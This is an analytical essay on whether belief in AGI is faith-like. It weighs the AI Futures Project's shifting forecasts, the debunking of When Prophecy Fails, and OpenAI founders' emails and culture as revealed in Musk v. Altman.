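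Cohen sees a parallel between the promise of salvation through AGI and the New Age movement of the 1970s and 1980s, whose followers expected a new era of spiritual well-being. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the older movement had more faith in people, because its followers believed they could change the world themselves. She says those who pursue AGI believe that only technology can save us, and adds that AGI's builders find the idea of "giving birth to machine gods" flattering. Heaven counts the expectation of apocalypse as well as the hope of paradise, which makes this criterion easy to meet. Yudkowsky, who has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.5 per cent, meets it without expecting AGI to save him.

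Kelly Joyce, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, gave Heaven a more ordinary explanation. In her view, the technology industry has long promised too much, and people believe it each time because they think technology is better than human beings. She too said "It's a religion", but she meant faith in technology generally. If she is right, belief in AGI needs no special explanation, and forecasts of AGI deserve the same caution as any sales pitch.

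Heaven says that AGI is not a conspiracy, "not exactly", that the analogy is imperfect, and that he does not mean to dismiss the field's "often jaw-dropping results". The biggest problem with the analogy is that people who expect AGI don't accuse a powerful group of a secret plot, as conspiracy theorists do. Heaven responds by asking whether the technology leaders who promote AGI are the hidden group. But then he is proposing a conspiracy himself, and it is an odd one because these leaders often and publicly announce what they are building.

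He also points out that AGI moved from the fringe to the mainstream, as some conspiracy theories have. Shane Legg, who suggested the name to Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, remembers "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling" at conferences in 2010. But continental drift also moved from the fringe to the mainstream, and it turned out to be true.

### The Jane Street remark and Krueger's reply

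A senior executive at an AI company, whom MIT Technology Review did not name, said that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. The executive said that if it were further off, companies couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm that hires many of the same mathematicians and programmers, and that if it were any closer, there would be no point.

Readers can't tell which company the executive works for, or whether the remark was a joke. The remark is evidence of what companies tell recruits, which may differ from what anyone there believes. Milton Mueller, who works on technology policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described a similar incentive. He said companies and governments gain by claiming they will reach AGI first, and can keep claiming it because nobody has agreed on what counts as reaching it. He objected to comparisons with the race for the atomic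 bomb for the same reason, calling it "crazy and dangerous" to suppose that the winner will hold ultimate power over everyone else.

This motive can't explain the views of David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. He thinks AGI may be about five years away, expects superhuman AI to kill everybody, and wants development to stop immediately. He also agrees with critics that the pursuit of AGI draws effort away from real problems such as health care. When Heaven suggested that AGI sounds like an article of faith, Krueger called this "completely backwards". He thinks the article of faith is that AGI won't happen, and that the sceptics are denying the obvious. He accepted that nobody knows for sure, and said only that there is no obvious reason why AGI won't come.

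The absence of an obvious obstacle is a reason to expect AGI at some point, but it hardly supports a forecast of five years. Vallor went too far in the other direction when she said "we really don't have any evidence for" AGI's imminent and inevitable arrival. Results that impress even Heaven are some evidence. The dispute is about how strong that evidence is, and dated forecasts are the best place to examine it.

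### How the forecasts have moved

Heaven's main factual claim is that deadlines for AGI "come and go with a shrug" while belief continues. Testing this requires dated forecasts that the same people have repeated over time, and the AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes some. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon afterwards build superintelligence. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. A median forecast is the date that the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late.

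The group mainly forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The table gives the two men's medians from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and its August successor. Lifland's 2025 figure is for a similar but somewhat stronger milestone. Kokotajlo's entry in that row relies on a LessWrong comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which placed the group's April 2026 timelines between their initial values and those of late 2025.

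| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Before mid-2028 | 2030 | |
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Later |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Earlier, by about 18 months |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | Slightly earlier than in April | Earlier |

Newspapers reported the change in the AI 2027 forecasts at the start of 2026 as a prophet postponing the end of the world. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that they had never been confident of 2027. They also complained that several newspapers had compared an old mode (the single most likely date) with a new median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 15 per cent in 2029, and 50 per cent in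 some later year or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. A reporter who compared the two would announce a delay of more than two years, although the forecast had not changed. Still, the medians did move later, and the group could expect people to remember the year in its scenario's title.

The AI Futures Project gave its reasons for the reversal in April. The main evidence came from METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, or growing about 4.5 times a year. He now thought it was doubling every 4 months, or growing 8 times a year. New models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed on the faster trend.

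Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task that an Automated Coder must manage with 80 per cent reliability from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. On this rough calculation, about a third of his 18-month shift came from a new judgement about what an Automated Coder must be able to do. The group also gave some weight to AI company researchers who expect automated research even sooner, though it noted that many other researchers have longer timelines.

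If forecasters were following the Jane Street rule, AGI would stay the same distance away as the years passed. Lifland's forecasts don't fit this pattern. In April 2025 he put his milestone roughly five years away. At the start of 2026 he put it six years away, but by April 2026 he put it a little over four years away, at about the same date he had first given.

The probability someone gives today to AGI by 2030 should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give it after seeing new evidence. Someone who knows that their dates always slip can foresee the next postponement, so they should make it now. A forecaster without this bias will find that progress is sometimes slower than expected and sometimes faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland have found both, so Heaven's description of believers as only ever pushing their dates back is wrong about them.

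The record is short, however, with one large move in each direction by two people who work together and discuss their numbers. Forecasters can also respond to evidence and still be wrong. A median that moves 18 months because of one quarter's news was not firmly based, and another quarter could move it back. The table also doesn't test the most general belief, which is that people will eventually build AGI and superintelligence and might do so soon. Lifland and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they still thought this, as they had in April 2025. That belief did not change in either the slow months or the fast ones.

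### Checking a scenario against events

The AI Futures Project's method is the opposite of the flexible scheme that Heaven describes. The group writes a detailed story of the future, then measures how fast real events are following it. In April 2026 it thought events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. In August it estimated 70 to 90 per cent, and calculated that a steady 75 per cent would produce an Automated Coder in mid-2027. Lifland told AXRP that such detail makes a story less likely to come true but gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

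The scenario contained some clear errors. In it, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the group accepts does not seem to have happened. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how much attention the public would pay to AI. The group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI does seem more prominent than a year ago even though the survey shows no change. Cohen would see this as a believer preferring the evidence that fits the belief, although readers know about the error because the group published it.

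The August update also made the forecasts harder to refute. The AI Futures Project now says that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Such a forecast is reasonable and may be more useful to policymakers, but if 2028 passes without an Automated Coder, the group could attribute the failure to regulation. To make that explanation testable, it would have to say in advance how much a given law should delay the milestone.

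Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on task length, company revenue and the speed of programmers, gave nearly the same date in August. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm" their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland looked at the results of one simplified model before he set his own numbers.

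### The disappointment over GPT-5

Heaven's example of belief surviving failure is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. Enthusiasts had expected a great leap and didn't get one. Heaven writes that they pushed their predictions back instead of taking this as evidence that AGI is unattainable, or at least unattainable with a language model.

Pushing a prediction back can be the correct response to a disappointing result. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving before 2030, a 50 per cent chance of arriving later, and a 20 per cent chance of never arriving. Then a new model disappoints, which is twice as likely to happen if AGI is not coming before 2030 than if it is. The three chances become about 18, 59 and 24 per cent. Most of the lost probability has moved to later dates, and the chance that AGI will ever arrive has fallen only from 80 to 76 per cent, so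 one poor release should change the expected date much more than the belief that AGI is coming. Heaven would have a stronger case if he could show the same people going through many disappointments without ever raising the chance they give to "never".

Later events also make GPT-5 a weak example. According to the AI Futures Project, progress in programming in the three to five months before April 2026 was faster than its forecasters had expected. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Anyone who concluded from GPT-5 that language models were near their limit would have been wrong, at least about programming.

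Measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers are less certain. The AI Futures Project reports that in surveys of Anthropic's employees, the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the earlier is a median among especially heavy users of Claude Code and the later is a geometric mean. The employees may also overrate their own product. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2 times.

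Kokotajlo then extrapolated. If *u* is the speed-up, he assumes that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a *u* of about 20. Getting from 2 to 20 means multiplying *u* − 1 by 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If the true speed-up today is METR's 1.04, the same calculation takes 8.9 doublings and gives the spring of 2030. His numbers also imply a speed-up of about 5 by June 2027, which can be checked sooner. If careful studies still find 2 or less then, he should move his date later or give up the method.

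This evidence weakens Heaven's claim that believers shift their deadlines whatever happens, and Vallor's claim that they have no evidence. It doesn't answer several of Heaven's other points. Fast progress in programming doesn't show that AI will soon match people at everything, and the AI Futures Project concedes that perhaps no finite task length on METR's scale corresponds to replacing programmers altogether. The executives still have the same incentives. The evidence also doesn't answer the complaint of Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the health-care company Lirio, who told MIT Technology Review that the money could go to problems "we already know" are real.

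The term "AGI" also remains vague. Legg said he had no especially clear definition in mind when he suggested the name, and was thinking of a field of study more than a machine. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* collects later attempts to define it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it as the ability to generate $100 billion in profit. A company could meet the profit test with a product that is useless at most jobs, or fail it with a machine as capable as any person if competitors sold the same thing cheaply.

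AGI has so many definitions that someone can announce it has arrived, or that it remains a year away, without making a claim that critics can check. This objection to the word has less force against forecasters who replace it with something narrower, such as the Automated Coder, though that definition still depends on guessing what a company would do if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI.

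### *When Prophecy Fails* and its critics

People who say that believers cling harder to a prophecy after it fails often cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It is about Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

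No saucer came, and early that morning Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now sought it and tried to win converts. Festinger explained such behaviour by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who have given up a job or a reputation for a prophecy find it painful to admit that it was false. If they have friends who share the belief, they can reduce the pain by continuing to believe, and each new convert makes the belief seem more plausible.

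Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, using Festinger's own papers, that the book's central claims are untrue and that the psychologists knew it. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. They sent letters to magazines, planned a book, and told visiting teenagers they were among the elect. Three days before the date, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

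The psychologists also interfered. Martin's group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with doubt and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up everything and could not let himself doubt, and his speech became a prime example of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that.

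The belief did not last either. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected spacemen to pick her up physically. The group dissolved. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in any of them. Researchers who looked for Festinger's effect in a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses generally found that a failed prophecy reduced recruitment or enthusiasm. Some scholars of religion still hold that most groups survive a failed prophecy, but Kelly replies that these scholars mostly study groups that survived, because the others are harder to find.

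The historian Aaron Gulyas was only partly convinced. He told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly had paid too little attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. He also thought that flaws in one study weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, noted that if Kelly is right, Festinger is a good example of his own theory, since he made a bold prediction, it failed, and he campaigned successfully to spread it.

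Kelly and Gulyas disagree partly about which belief to count. Martin soon stopped believing in the flood and the rescue, but she believed in messages from space for the rest of her life. The charge against AGI believers has the same ambiguity. Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their dates but kept their general expectation. Whether that is stubborn depends on whether a missed date is evidence against the general expectation. For Martin it plainly was, because the messages were her only reason to expect the flood or the spacemen. A missed date is weaker evidence against a forecaster's expectation when the reasons for it include the measured performance of actual machines. In either case, *When Prophecy Fails* can no longer support a general law that disappointment strengthens belief.

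### A test for January 2028

Some people who worry about AI have asked for a test of their own beliefs. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post by someone who joined the rationalist community in 2011, proposes that the community pause and reconsider its focus on doom if January 2028 feels "basically like it does today". The post compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level. The investor decides while calm, so that hope can't interfere later.

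The author thinks the danger is real but suspects that the alarm partly has another source. Talk about AI seems to grow ever more urgent without arriving anywhere, like a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever. The author suggests that some people carry pain from early childhood and express it by seeing the world as horrifying. This debunking argument comes with no evidence for its causal premise, and the author admits that it may be false and would be hard to disprove, which is why the author proposes waiting until 2028 instead of demanding a change now.

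The author also anticipates that if the predictions in *AI 2027* fail, people could say the warning worked, since it attracted so much attention. He or she asks readers to work out beforehand what they would expect to see if the warning had prevented the disaster, and what they would expect if fear had distorted the forecast. If companies and governments change course and cite such warnings as the reason, that favours the first explanation. If nobody changes course and AI improves more slowly than the scenario predicted, people can't credit the warning.

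The first commenter to reply objected to the date, saying that most people they know with reasonably short timelines consider 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and that *AI 2027* is much more aggressive than the typical forecast. Most of these people don't expect anything terrible by 2028, so they would learn little from a quiet January. The objection is sound, but it also shows why outsiders grow suspicious, because a believer has turned down a proposed test without suggesting another. The commenter did name one development that might matter, the point when spending more money is no longer enough to scale up AI and the world has to make many more chips.

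"Basically like it does today" is also too loose, as the author says. Someone who is frightened in 2028 will probably report that things feel worse. A better test would use numbers people wrote down earlier, such as Kokotajlo's speed-up for programmers or the date by which he gives the Automated Coder an even chance of arriving.

An earlier test is Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. A researcher writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that the prediction was imprecise, rewrote it so that events could prove it true or false, and gave the new version about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. The researcher also thinks society is badly underprepared for such systems. If the date passes without them, Anthropic will have made a serious error and should explain what it got wrong, but the researcher will have no reason to worry less.

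## OpenAI's plan for a "Manhattan Project for AI"

Private messages can help show whether the founders of AI companies believe what they tell the public, which dated forecasts cannot. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many such messages public. Musk accused two of his co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's mission as a nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

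### The email of 25 May 2015

At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups. In an email from the court record, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should "start a Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. He suggested that a nonprofit would ensure the technology "belongs to the world", while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation".

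Altman moved quickly from the claim that nobody can stop AI to the proposal that he and Musk should build it. Even if AI is certain to arrive, a new competitor can change how soon it arrives and how carefully people build it. Suppose Google alone would handle AGI well with probability *g*, and the new laboratory would do so with a higher probability *n*. The new laboratory has a chance *w* of finishing first, but the competition makes everyone hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by *c* whoever wins. Founding it then helps only if

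*w* × (*n* − *g*) > *c*.

If the laboratory has a one-in-five chance of winning and would be 10 percentage points safer than Google, the expected gain in safety is 2 points. The world is worse off if the extra haste reduces safety by more than that. Altman did not estimate these quantities in his email.

Musk later thought *w* was tiny. In January 2018 he told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". The same day, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, warned him that publishing research without being able to compete might be "making things worse", because Google could copy it for free. Both favoured attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which gave them a reason to be pessimistic, and they turned out to be wrong about its prospects. But if they had been right, the case for founding OpenAI would have failed by its own logic.

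### What the plan took from the original

Altman borrowed the gathering of talent and the race from the Manhattan Project. The table compares his plan with the original project and with later messages, using The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

| Manhattan Project | Altman's plan in 2015 | Later developments |
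|---|---|---|
| Many leading scientists working together | Many of the top 50 researchers, starting with a group of 7 to 10 | OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016. |
| A race against Germany | A race against Google | In 2017 Musk and Brockman also worried about China. |
| Government ownership and army command | A nonprofit and a board of private individuals | Brockman expected an eventual "Government project". |
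| Secrecy | Continuing discussion of what to publish | Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, expected to publish less as AI came closer. |
| A world war | No equivalent | No equivalent |

Altman developed the plan in a June 2015 email, proposing that a private group govern the project instead of the state. Its members would be himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and when it wasn't obvious what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". The five would not have had to answer to voters, as Roosevelt did at least in principle.

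Altman also improved his first proposal's plan for paying researchers. In May he had suggested that they would get rich if the project worked, which would give them a reason to hurry. In June he wrote that their financial reward should be "uncorrelated to what they build", and suggested paying part of it in Y Combinator shares. Musk agreed to everything, though in November he objected that the shares would muddy people's incentives. The safeguard did not last, since employees of the for-profit unit that OpenAI founded in 2019 earn money from shares in it, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*.

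The government came back into the plan in July 2017. Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper article about China's ambitions in AI and wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and set out a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018, and then to a "Government project (when: ??)". The next lines are redacted in the court copy, so the public can't tell whether he meant a contract, a partnership or a state takeover.

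The comparison with a wartime race also depends on how close Google was to AGI. In February 2016 Musk thought the chance that DeepMind, Google's AI company, would build AGI would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". DeepMind did not build AGI in that time, but this is only weak evidence against a forecast of 10 per cent. Musk's rule about competitors is more worrying, because if every laboratory follows it, each will race against rivals that are less advanced than it believes, as the Americans did in the 1940s.

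### What the founders offered researchers

The phrase "Manhattan Project" was part of the pitch to Musk, and the founders used a different pitch for researchers. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that their announcement should appeal mostly to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wanted the public to root for them too. He also thought the planned figure of $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not give. At the trial he testified that he had given roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

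Recruitment even influenced the search for a name. In an exchange published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Brockman suggested "Cogito", Latin for "I think". Musk liked it and replied that most people wouldn't get the Latin, "but the ones we want to join will".

On 8 December, Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs and wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The draft described a nonprofit that would benefit humanity and spread AI as widely as possible. In it, Musk acknowledged that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and hoped that the goal would matter more to the best people in the field. Neither his version nor Altman's revision mentioned the bomb, Google or human extinction.

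The pay was low by the standards of the field. The first offer letters gave a salary of $175,000 and a share in Y Combinator's start-ups. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, according to *OpenAI Email Archives*. By February 2016 new recruits were getting $175,000 and an expected bonus of $125,000. One candidate was earning $800,000 at Facebook, so joining would have cut his pay by more than 60 per cent. Brockman reported that the candidate was close to saying yes but worried about the cut.

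The founders used money as well as the mission to keep staff. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". He told Musk that the staff were "all motivated by the mission" but suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Brockman also calculated that a $125,000 bonus taken in Y Combinator stock might be worth about $750,000 after eight years, and said this number "sounds a lot more impressive".

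The mission therefore partly substituted for salary. This helped OpenAI, which had less money than Google, but it is also evidence that the recruits cared about the mission, since those who only wanted money had better offers. Some may still have been betting on the stock, or have wanted to work with colleagues they admired. Brockman wrote in 2018 that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

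### Openness as a way to recruit

In January 2016 Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from a critic whom The Verge identifies as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis warned that giving AI research away would not solve the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous". He was a competitor, but he supported his warning with a link to a detailed blog post.

Sutskever accepted much of the argument. He reasoned that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was the right short-term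 strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied that he agreed.

Two months later, a fact checker from Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman replied, in an answer he cleared with Musk, that this was the best approach for now but that it might later be better to hold back a dangerous technology. His answer described the policy accurately, but it gave benefit to the world as the only reason for openness and left out recruitment. The launch announcement, which promised to spread the technology "as broadly as possible", gave no indication that the founders expected to stop giving away all their research.

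Altman later saw openness as a way to hinder competitors. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He also told the board that OpenAI's model would be better aligned than the alternatives and posed little real risk. Both the commercial and safety reasons supported the release, so it is unclear from the email which one motivated him.

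### Testing the charge that it was only marketing

Critics often dismiss talk of saving or destroying the world as marketing. If that is all it is, founders should drop it when no customer, recruit or investor is listening. Altman's email of May 2015 is a poor test, because he was asking for help from Musk, a very rich man who feared AI. Both a sincere believer and a good salesman would have written it, so it is weak evidence of his motives. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk told the jury AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's founding to a quarrel in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist". His testimony is also weak evidence, because his lawsuit depended on persuading the jury that OpenAI had begun as a charitable response to the danger he described.

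Messages that might annoy their reader are more informative. In February 2016 Musk, OpenAI's main funder, wrote that working out how AI could learn concepts "doesn't sound super hard". Sutskever answered that this was only one of several unsolved problems and that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". If Sutskever had only been trying to sell the project, he would have had little reason to dampen Musk's enthusiasm.

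In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" by Hassabis or anyone else. Nine minutes later Musk replied, "Guys, I've had enough", and said he would stop funding them unless they committed to the nonprofit.

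Sutskever and Brockman had a stake in that negotiation, and the fear of a dictator was a convenient argument for giving Musk less power. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. But if they had thought AGI was just a slogan, they would have had less reason to risk losing their largest source of money over who would control AGI.

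Musk's messages from 2015 are also fairly good evidence, because he had the money. He told Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief". He gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, though he also sought control of it and later founded a competitor, xAI.

The evidence about Altman is weaker, because he was usually writing to someone whose help he wanted. In August 2018 he sent Musk the terms for investing in the new for-profit company and wrote, "I'm not doing this for the money anyway". The terms warned investors to treat their money as a kind of donation, since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, thought a plain for-profit structure did not fit the "noble cause for humanity" narrative. In February 2023, when Musk texted that "the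 fate of civilization is at stake", Altman replied "i agree with that", according to Internal Tech Emails. But he was trying to persuade Musk to stop attacking OpenAI in public and had nothing to lose by agreeing.

Even Altman's co-founders were unsure about his motives. In their September 2017 email, they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and asked how it connected to his political goals. He replied to the group the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

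A diary should be better evidence than any of these messages, since its author has no reader to persuade. Musk's lawyers quoted a November 2017 entry from Brockman's diary to argue that Musk's co-founders secretly had other plans for the company. OpenAI's reply, *The truth Elon left out*, disputes Musk's account of the negotiations. They disagree about whether Brockman meant to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, but he could have broken a promise about its legal form while sincerely believing that AGI was coming.

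The messages are strong evidence against the claim that Sutskever, Brockman and Musk privately thought AGI was nonsense, but they don't show that the founders' motives were pure. In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and listed ways to keep it. One was to work harder on safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Another was to "be perceived as" providing a public good to researchers. He could have cared about the danger and also seen that a reputation for caring was useful. The exhibits also can't show how often the founders talked like this, because the two sides' lawyers chose what to put in evidence.

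A sincere belief can still be false. In July 2017 Sutskever forecast that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would consistently win programming competitions. He also expected OpenAI to solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool an AI system, by the end of August. None of this happened on time. He made the forecasts in an email asking for more money and computers, which may explain their optimism, but founders can also persuade themselves that such forecasts are true.

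### "Feel the AGI"

The best-known stories about religion at an AI company come from a November 2023 article in The Atlantic, based on conversations with ten current and former OpenAI employees. In the passage that Gravestein quotes, three people who had worked with Sutskever, by then chief scientist, said he had begun "to behave like a spiritual leader". His constant refrain was "feel the AGI", and he led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party in a San Francisco science museum. Two people "familiar with the event" said that at a leadership retreat in 2023, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy he had commissioned from a local artist to represent an AI that does not meet its makers' objectives.

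The journalist Karen Hao, who co-wrote the article, also wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about the company, so the book is not an independent check on the article. She interviewed about 90 current and former employees for the book, according to Fortune (2025), but that does not mean that all of them saw the chant or the fire. The Atlantic's two sources for the effigy were familiar with the retreat but may not have been there. The article also appeared just after Sutskever and other board members had removed Altman as chief executive, when many colleagues were angry with Sutskever.

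In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao said that "quasi-religious movements" have developed within Silicon Valley. Gravestein goes further and calls the belief that AGI will arrive in this decade or the next "entirely faith-based", because science has not settled whether anyone can build it. But an unsettled outcome does not make a forecast a matter of faith, since people also forecast elections before the result is known.

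A chant and a fire that bind a group together might count as religious under a functional definition of religion, but many secular groups have similar customs. Walmart employees have long performed a company cheer, and football fans chant at games. The party came at the end of 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the staff also had something to celebrate. Brockman and Altman both valued morale, and Altman told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI had "incredible team spirit".

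The effigy is hard to read as an object of worship, because it stood for the kind of AI that OpenAI was supposed to prevent. Religious people do burn images of evil, as Hindus do with the demon king Ravana at Dussehra. But the British burn Guy Fawkes every November mostly without religious feeling, and people in San Francisco's technology industry know the wooden figure at Burning Man. According to The Atlantic, the fire symbolised OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles, which a manager might also affirm without any religious meaning.

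In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who worked closely with OpenAI, wrote in a text that Sutskever "has been a very good spiritual leader". She was recommending him in a discussion of which OpenAI researchers Musk might hire for Tesla, so she probably meant that he inspired people and held the team together. Colleagues who later used the phrase may have meant the same. Her text shows that he had this role years before the chants and that journalists didn't invent the description.

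People can laugh while chanting "feel the AGI" and still expect AGI soon, and Sutskever's private forecasts leave little doubt that he did. Showing worship would take further testimony, such as accounts of colleagues who deferred to him on technical questions against the evidence, or who lost standing because they wouldn't join in. The events of November 2023 are evidence against this. Sutskever had told three board members that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. He then helped to remove Altman, but employees protested and Altman was back within five days. If the employees had seen Sutskever as a prophet, they would probably have sided with him, although they also had jobs and shares to protect.

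According to Hao's book, Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker" during a meeting in the summer of 2023, and a researcher interrupted to ask what he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he answered, adding that going in would be optional. Futurism's *Hunker Down* attributes the exchange to a researcher who heard it, and Fortune attributes it to people who were present. Futurism describes Sutskever as matter-of-fact, although his answer sounds like a joke.

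The headline of VICE's *OpenAI Co-Founder Wanted a Doomsday Bunker in Case AGI Caused the Rapture* presents the bunker as part of a belief about the end of the world. Fortune gives a more political reason for it. Sutskever thought that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology so badly that the scientists who built it would need protection. Musk and Brockman had expressed a similar fear about China in 2017. On this account, the bunker resembles the guarded laboratory at Los Alamos more than the Rapture, in which believers leave the Earth and need no shelter. The witnesses describe only what Sutskever said, however, and mention no site or budget that would show he was making a plan.

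## Anthropic and the history of the atomic bomb

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a 900-page history that won a Pulitzer Prize, has become "essential reading" for staff there, Cory Weinberg reported in The Information's *Visiting Anthropic’s Favorite Atomic Author*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, counts it among his favourite books. According to Weinberg, Amodei identifies with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control.

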